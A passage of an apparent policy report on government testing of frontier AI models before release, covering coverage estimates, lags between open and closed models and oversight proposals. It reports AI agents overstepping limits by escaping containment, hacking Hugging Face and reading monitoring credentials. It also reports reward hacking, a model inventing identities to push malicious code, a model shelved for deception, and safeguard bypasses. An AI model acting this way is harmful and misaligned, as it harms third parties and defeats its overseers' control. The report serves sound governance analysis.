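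| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

An internal team saw related behaviour a month before the security tool's first alert, which came two weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled the investigation in early July did not know how extensively the agents had been exchanging messages and sharing findings. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in a week after the break-in ended, and by then the victim had already told the public.

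Hugging Face suffered the most. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and misused accounts on other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

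OpenAI's training had probably made this behaviour more likely. In earlier tasks, models had sometimes received rewards after cheating or tampering with the software around them. The hacking test also gave the agents few good ways to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

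Customers' versions were much better protected. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident.

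### Whether a government tester had seen the research model

There is no documented government test of the research model. OpenAI's July disclosure cites UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but mentions no government test of the research model. Its August account does not mention government testers. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing on the incident, but does not report that the government knew of the model earlier. Two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behaviour afterwards at OpenAI's invitation.

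A confidential test is possible but unlikely. OpenAI began the relevant training in May at the earliest, and agents were on the internet by 8 July, so testers would have had at most ten weeks to learn of the model, get access and test it. OpenAI also planned no release, so it had no obvious occasion to offer them the model.

A government test might not have prevented the break-in. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Government testers' results for public models were part of that evidence. A high score for the research model would have added to it, but OpenAI already knew the model was good at hacking and was running the evaluation to find out how good.

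The more useful information was about OpenAI's practices: agents had got around their restrictions in May, nobody had stopped the evaluation in June, and the usual monitors were off. A standard capability test does not cover any of this. Outsiders would have needed access to the company's security alerts or staff to find it.

Existing laws might also have missed the model. A handful of people using a research prototype may not count as "extensive" internal use under SB 53. Less than three months passed between the start of the model's main training and its shutdown, so California's quarterly summaries could have come too late to be useful.

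The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that cites the incident, would leave a similar gap. Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But it would require reports of serious events only when they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The July break-in happened during such testing. The gap may exist because the draft dates from 13 July, before the incident became public.

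OpenAI has since tightened its rules. It paused some training and now requires monitors on evaluations in which capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also plans to test the alignment of models it uses only internally. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI would introduce safeguards earlier in development. These measures address much of what went wrong in July, but they rely on the company to check itself.

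In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cryptography findings

Two cases from the autumn involved unreleased models that the public heard about because their developers chose to talk about them.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. (GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI did release that month, is a different model.) Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said GPT-6.1 Astra had not met the company's alignment standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

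OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, which counts in favour of company testing. It is unclear whether a government tester had also examined the model. A government test would have been easier to arrange for this model than for the July research model, because this one had a release date.

Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but the company may still use it internally. OpenAI has not said publicly what it did with GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it. Researchers might still find such a model useful and accept risks that customers would not. However, a model that strays beyond its assigned tasks is also dangerous in a research environment, as the July incident showed.

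On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

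The government had some time to act before the public knew of the discovery. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms in use, according to The Record.

Officials therefore learned of an important capability before any public release, as pre-deployment testing intends, but they did so because two companies reported their findings. A routine government test might well have missed it, because most hacking tests consist of prepared tasks, while finding a new weakness in cryptography takes open-ended research on an unsolved problem. The companies also decided when to tell the government, and it is not publicly known how long after the discovery they did so.

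### Unreleased models that testers do see

In May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had evaluated unreleased models, which suggests that testers can also evaluate models that are not about to be released.

NIST did not name the models, which makes its statement less informative. "Unreleased" could describe a research prototype that only employees use, a product a few weeks from launch, or a model available to selected partners. Selected partners had access to Mythos Preview when NIST made the statement, and the government was evaluating it that spring. The statement could be accurate even if CAISI had never seen a model that its developer intended to keep in-house.

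The White House framework's preference for near-final versions makes sense for a review of public releases. An early version may have faults that the developer later fixes, as an early version of o1 did in 2024, so testers may spend scarce time on results that soon go out of date. A near-final version also better shows what customers will be able to do.

Testing a near-final version of a model is a poor guide to the risks inside the company. A model intended only for research never has a near-final version to submit. Even if a model is heading for release, employees may have used earlier versions with fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that a test of the customer version could badly mislead officials about how the same model behaves in a research environment.

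*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, has the same limit. It recommends that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, so it would not have required one for the model behind the July incident. It also would not give CAISI the power to block a release.

### Proposals for earlier access

Stix and colleagues proposed that companies write a system card before they start using a highly capable model internally and share the card with selected government agencies. It would describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. In return, the government could help companies obtain energy and protect their models from theft. The companies would also test for scheming before internal use, restrict who can use the model and agree on emergency plans with the government.

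A card would be fairly easy to produce, and officials would at least learn from it that a model exists. Its weakness is that the company would write it. OpenAI could have prepared an accurate card for its research model in May and still been surprised in July, when the model had received more training and agents had found new ways around their restrictions.

Kwon and Casper considered which events should trigger an assessment. One option is to assess a model if the company relies on its work, if it can reach sensitive systems, or if it runs with reduced safeguards. This would have covered the July research model because of its reduced safeguards, however few people used it. But regulators would depend on the company to report those facts. A threshold for the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to check, though it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous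 ones.

Another suggestion was for companies to keep records of changes to internal models and let regulators inspect them periodically. UK AISI's 2024 proposal to test models during training had a similar aim.

A more ambitious version would place government evaluators inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with access to monitoring data as it comes in. At an AI company, a resident evaluator could test new internal models, read security alerts and ask why staff had let an evaluation continue. The evaluator might have questioned the decision of 27 June. But the company could still have overruled an evaluator who had no power to stop a test, and one who checked only the models' scores might not have noticed a problem.

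#### Security

Every additional person or organisation with access to an unreleased model could provide another route for theft. Internal models are attractive targets for foreign governments because they may be more capable than any model on sale. Placing evaluators at the company avoids sending the weights elsewhere, but gives more people access to its most sensitive systems.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. In late July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack in UK AISI hacking evaluations that had internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the institute had found 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left publicly accessible. UK AISI had not clearly told the agents what they could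 do online, which may have contributed.

The institute noticed the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. Earlier that month, OpenAI had taken 11 days to detect that its agents were back on the internet. The two cases are not fully comparable, because OpenAI's agents had done far more to get around their restrictions, but they give little support to the idea that models are always safer in the developer's hands. Government and private test environments both failed in July, and earlier government access would require test environments at least as secure as the best private ones.

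#### Cost

Internal models can change daily, so a single test soon goes out of date. Continuous oversight needs people who understand both the models and the company's software, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. If CAISI placed two resident evaluators at each of the five companies it has agreements with, and each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, the ten would cost $3 million. That is almost a third of CAISI's annual allocation, excluding computing power.

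Officials could reduce the burden by focusing on models that are clearly more capable than the best public ones or that run with unusual permissions, but they would still need a reliable way to identify those models. Requirements that covered too much ordinary research could also slow useful work, including safety research, without making anyone much safer.

#### Secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their training methods and research plans. A resident evaluator would see both and might later work for a competitor. Documents held by a government can also leak or become public through freedom of information requests. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine already handle confidential business information, so these problems can be solved, though building the necessary facilities and writing the rules takes time.

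The public also has an interest in knowing what the evaluators find, which competes with confidentiality. If officials test internal models in secret and publish nothing, outsiders will have to trust both the company and the government. CAISI's recent silence about named models makes that trust harder. One compromise would be to publish the number of internal models examined, the general subjects of the tests and whether the company fixed any serious problems, while keeping the models' designs and the most dangerous findings confidential.

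Voluntary access would also let the company decide which internal models to show. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, or a ban on new public releases until the company meets its duties for internal models. Either penalty would require someone to discover the violation. For a model that never leaves the company, that person would most likely be an employee, so Kwon and Casper consider legal protection for whistleblowers essential.

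## How much frontier capability government testers see before release

Because the gaps in testing overlap, measuring their combined size requires going through the main releases one by one. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI publishes a list of the models it tested before release, so a count has to rely on system cards, testers' reports and news stories. The result depends mostly on what one assumes about releases for which these sources contain no information on government testing.

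### Which models count

Indices change during the year, so taking every model above a certain score on one index may not be a consistent way to select models, though it would be the simplest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Artificial Analysis uses different evaluations in different versions of its Intelligence Index, so scores from January and October may not be comparable.

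The count below therefore uses a looser rule and covers 20 models that became publicly available between December 2025 and early December 2026. A closed model qualifies if it was near the top of a general ranking, if testers or competitors used it as a reference point for the frontier, or if a large developer launched it as a rival to the leading models. An open-weight model qualifies if it was rated the best available in a published comparison, either overall or at hacking, and either worldwide or among American models.

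*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index on 23 October: Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon with 53 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's own index that autumn, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1. No xAI model appears in either group, and the table below has no row for xAI.

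The rule leaves out models released when the same company already had a stronger one. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic also places Sonnet 5 below its best models. Mythos Preview is missing because it was never released publicly. Each later Mythos model shares a row with its Fable counterpart because the two are forms of the same model. According to Anthropic's card for the first pair, Fable blocks high-risk work in biology and hacking, while Mythos allows it for selected partners.

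| Model | Developer | Public release | Government test before release? | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | Unclear | OpenAI had agreements in both countries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Unclear | UK AISI tested it, timing uncertain |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April 2026 | Unclear | Meta had no known agreement |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | Unclear | UK AISI tested it, timing uncertain |
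| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | No | CAISI and UK AISI tested it after release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Unclear | UK AISI tested its twin, Mythos 5, in July and perhaps earlier |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | No | CAISI and UK AISI tested it after release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Mid-2026 | Unclear | US officials learned of its capabilities early; UK AISI tested it by July |
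| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | No | Both institutes tested it after launch but before its weights came out |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | No | CAISI published results on 17 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | Unclear | UK AISI did not get its twin, Mythos 5.1; a US test is likely |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Yes | UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 | Unclear | Reportedly kept from UK AISI until US testers had finished |
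| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | By 23 October 2026 | Unclear | Google had agreements in both countries |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | Unclear | No known test |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | By 11 November 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic had agreements in both countries |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Mid-November 2026 | Unclear | No known test |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Yes | UK AISI, according to the system card |
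| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 | Unclear | Google had agreements in both countries |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 (weights) | Unclear | Amazon has no known agreement |

A "yes" requires a named government tester and good evidence that the tester had the model before the public did. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly weaker than for GPT-6 Astra, because UK AISI's findings could have been added to the system card up to four days after release.

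Some system cards mention outside testing without making clear whether a government did it. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that "a partner" saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The partner could have been a government body or a private company.

### Between 10% and 80%

The share of releases tested is a weighted average. Each model *i* gets a value *t* of 1 if a government tested it before release and 0 if not, and a weight *w* for how much it should count:

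coverage = sum of (*wᵢ* × *tᵢ*) / sum of *wᵢ*

If every release has a weight of 1, the measure is the number of tested models divided by 20. Its range is very wide because 14 cases are unclear.

| Assumption about the unclear cases | Tested models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No government tested any of them | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Governments tested the six with some published sign of early access | 8 of 20 | 40% |
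| Governments tested all those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Governments tested all of them | 16 of 20 | 80% |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low, because CAISI rarely confirms tests of named American models. The highest is also implausible. For it to be right, Moonshot and Alibaba must have secretly given unreleased models to a Western government, and Meta must have done the same with Muse Spark two months before US officials were pressing it to submit its models.

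The six models in the second row are Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The evidence for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is indirect. News reports in September described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that UK AISI had missed, which implies that it had seen the others. That claim was apparently wrong about Claude 3 in 2024, so it deserves only moderate trust. UK AISI was measuring GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol around the time of their release. The best evidence for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 is an American official's statement that it was standard policy for the US to review new frontier models before foreign testing.

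The true share is therefore probably between 40% and 60%. The tested models would all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which released 12 of the 20 models. Governments may have tested most of those 12 before release. The other eight models came from Meta, Amazon and four Chinese developers, and none has a documented pre-deployment test.

The lower bound depends somewhat on which models are counted. The list omits several versions that fall between those in the table, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Adding those three would make the lower bound 9% if none had a documented test and 22% if all did. Starting the count a month earlier would add Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which UK AISI saw before release, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested only after release. The lower bound would then be 4 of 23, or 17%.

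### Weighting by users

A release that a hundred million people use arguably matters more than one that a few thousand use. Weighting releases by users would probably raise the share that government testers see in advance, because the most popular chatbots come from companies with testing agreements. But developers usually publish user figures for an app rather than for each model in it, so the weighted share can't be calculated from published data.

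A hypothetical example shows how much the missing figures matter. Suppose that of every 100 people using these companies' newest models, 60 use OpenAI's, 25 use Google's, 10 use Anthropic's and 5 use other developers'. If all 60 OpenAI users were on GPT-6.2 Astra, at least 60% of users would have a model with a documented test, compared with 10% of releases. But OpenAI also offers smaller, cheaper models, and if 40 of the 60 were using ones that no government had tested, the minimum would drop to 20%.

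Two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September and were among the models reportedly kept from UK AISI. People who pay little or nothing are more likely to get smaller models like these than the flagship.

Open models would carry more weight if usage were measured by the amount of text processed rather than the number of users. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, Fireworks processed over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, mainly by hosting open models. That was twice the daily volume of OpenAI's service for programmers at the end of March. The dates are five months apart, and the OpenAI figure excludes ChatGPT, so open models may not be ahead. Still, businesses evidently use open-weight models at a scale that a count of chatbot users would miss.

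Neither weighting is ideal for national security, because a model with few users can be very dangerous if one of them is a capable attacker. It would be better to weight each model by how far it exceeds what was already public. Government testers would probably do better on this measure, because UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 around their launch and saw in them some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability. The measure would still depend on good tests of every model, including the ones governments had missed.

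### Britain's month without new models

Coverage also depends on which government one asks about. In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to several leading American models.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The company wrote in its announcement that only US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to expand access. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week. The Cabinet Office said it continued to work closely with Anthropic.

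Politico revealed on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. "This has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out," an administration official said.

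*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identified the models concerned as Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three had launched two days before Politico's story, so UK AISI had already missed the chance to test them before release.

The official's account doesn't fit GPT-6 Astra very well. Either American testers had finished with that model before early September, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested. The White House was already taking more control over launches in the summer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and cites *CNBC*'s sources as saying it had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told *CNBC* that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

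Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asked why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after letting the institute test Mythos 5, which was also restricted. The most obvious explanation is the American request. Another possible explanation is the July incident, when agents in a UK AISI hacking test attacked real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and in one case it invented identities to press a volunteer programmer into accepting malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations afterwards. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic declined to comment on the American request.

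The July incident also made a British test of Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, more valuable. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic warned that these figures do not predict real behaviour. UK AISI was well placed to check the improvement because it had seen the original problem and had worked with Anthropic in unusual depth. In 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development, and had changed its defences because of their findings.

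On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give models to Britain before release. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies had immediately responded to the story. UK AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 the following month suggest that OpenAI, at least, did resume giving access.

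If American testers examined every model that Britain missed, total government coverage may not have fallen. But the public record became less complete, because developers often name UK AISI in their system cards, while CAISI seldom confirms its work on American models. The table can therefore list a model as "unclear" rather than "yes" when CAISI tests it instead of UK AISI.

### What the testers' own totals show

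CAISI reported a total of more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives UK AISI's latest total as "over 30" models between November 2023 and December 2025. Both institutes have done substantial work, but a coverage rate cannot be calculated from these totals.

CAISI's total includes evaluations before and after release, so a single model tested before release, at launch and again with better tools could count three times. Some of the evaluations may also have been of Chinese models that CAISI downloaded. NIST published the figure while announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so much of the earlier work on closed models probably involved only Anthropic and OpenAI.

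UK AISI's total is easier to interpret because it counts models, but it combines tests done before and after release. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, so its total implies about 15 more in its second. The table lists more than that, with 20 releases from roughly one year. UK AISI probably could not have tested all 20 thoroughly at its 2025 pace, even if every developer had offered its model in time.

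The totals also can't be converted into coverage rates, because neither institute has published a list of the models that should have been tested. Adding the totals together would count some models twice, since the institutes sometimes test the same model.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body, supervised by the US government, that would develop tests to help define which models count as frontier models. Developers would voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release, and the rules could later become law. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, welcomed the proposal as unusually specific for Google. If the body published a list of frontier models and which of them had gone through the tests, anyone could calculate the share tested, which requires a total that is now missing.

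CAISI still publishes some results, such as its September assessment of GLM-5.3. But that assessment, like its other main ones in 2026, was of a Chinese model that people could already use. The public learns least about the American models to which CAISI has early access.

### Indices that grade developers

No known index scores developers on whether a government tested their models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes close because its company survey includes questions about external testing before deployment. Those questions cover private evaluators as well as governments, and the companies report their own answers.

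Other assessments are less directly related to government testing. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares the card's transparency and how far outsiders can verify it with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and cards from OpenAI and Google. A developer could do well on transparency even if no government had seen its model, as long as it clearly said so.

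*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, uses 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Most have the necessary institutions but are weaker at evaluating models and verifying that developers comply. Fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. These weaknesses are a reason to expect low testing coverage outside the United States and Britain, but the report does not estimate that coverage.

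A useful index would need four facts about each release: the date the tester got access, the version it received, the date of public release and whether the developer fixed the problems the tester found. Companies could publish the first three without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### How far open models are behind

An untested model has the same weight in the coverage measure whether it leads the frontier or trails it by a year. The capability lag measures how long it takes for an ability that testers first saw in a closed model to appear in one that anyone can download.

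Two estimates from late 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones seem to disagree. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. Its measure, the Cyber ECI, combines results from different hacking tests on one scale. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that scale (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka put the lag at about three months on a general index.

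Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time, and finding the first day on which a public closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

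The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind. It scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached in June, so it lagged by 175 days when Amazon released the weights on 1 December.

The table puts these figures beside earlier ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI.

| Source | Date | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
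| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (American models: 6 months) |

The estimates mostly agree when they measure the same kind of ability. Epoch AI's estimates for general ability are three and four months, close to Raschka's. Its longer estimate is for hacking, where UK AISI found a similar lag. Open models also trail by about seven months in Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, so hacking isn't the only skill in which they are further behind. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer than any in the table, partly because of the benchmarks it chose.

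Timing explains some of the rest, because Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, before the weights of K3.1 Pro were available. That model might have shortened the lag in hacking too, though probably by less than the lag in general ability, because Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data.

The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, using 17 benchmarks in total. Training on public benchmark questions may have raised the open models' scores. Clark suspected something like this in Kimi K3, and thought that open models often generalise less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but UK AISI's results are consistent with this view. GLM-5.2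 lagged by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on a long simulated attack.

Lags in months can also change with small differences in score or the choice of index. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 14 points lower, at 323 like Ergo, its lag in November would have been 148 days instead of 64, because Fable 5 had already reached that level in June. On Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index, the first closed model to match Kimi was Opus 5.5, which launched 43 days before Kimi's weights came out.

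A constant time lag can hide a growing gap in ability. In May, Epoch AI found that open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind on its general index. Fable 5.1 later scored 166 on that index, and its successor scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic gained those 8 points in about ten weeks. At that rate, a three-month lag means a larger gap in ability than it did in spring.

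### What a short lag means for testing only closed models

Testing a closed model also helps officials predict what open models will be able to do. If they learn in April that a closed model can break into a company's network, they can expect a downloadable model to be able to do the same within months. UK AISI calls this lag between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders.

If officials get a closed model 30 days before its public release, Kimi's lag of 64 days means they would know about a general ability roughly three months before anyone could download a model that has it. With the lag Epoch AI reports for hacking, they would have seven to eight months. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so testers who saw those models could have even longer.

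Defenders can do a lot in that time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

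The warning is less useful for questions that depend on the particular model. A test of Mythos Preview could not have shown how easily attackers would get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to finish its own safety work. An outside test during that delay could have found the weakness before the weights were public.

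An open model can also be dangerous when it is months behind the leading closed models. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that were visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. The model worked out which flaw each fix addressed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders would have had to deliver the fixes faster to prevent such attacks.

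Ergo shows how quickly the lag could undermine a review limited to closed models. In August, a White House official expected open models to come under the review framework once they matched the Mythos class and GPT-5.6. Ergo matched Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on Raschka's general measure. Nobody has published a comparison of their hacking ability, which the framework reportedly measures, and Ergo may well be weaker there. But Ergo, an American open-weight model, is now close enough to the official's condition that a government test would be needed to tell whether it meets it.
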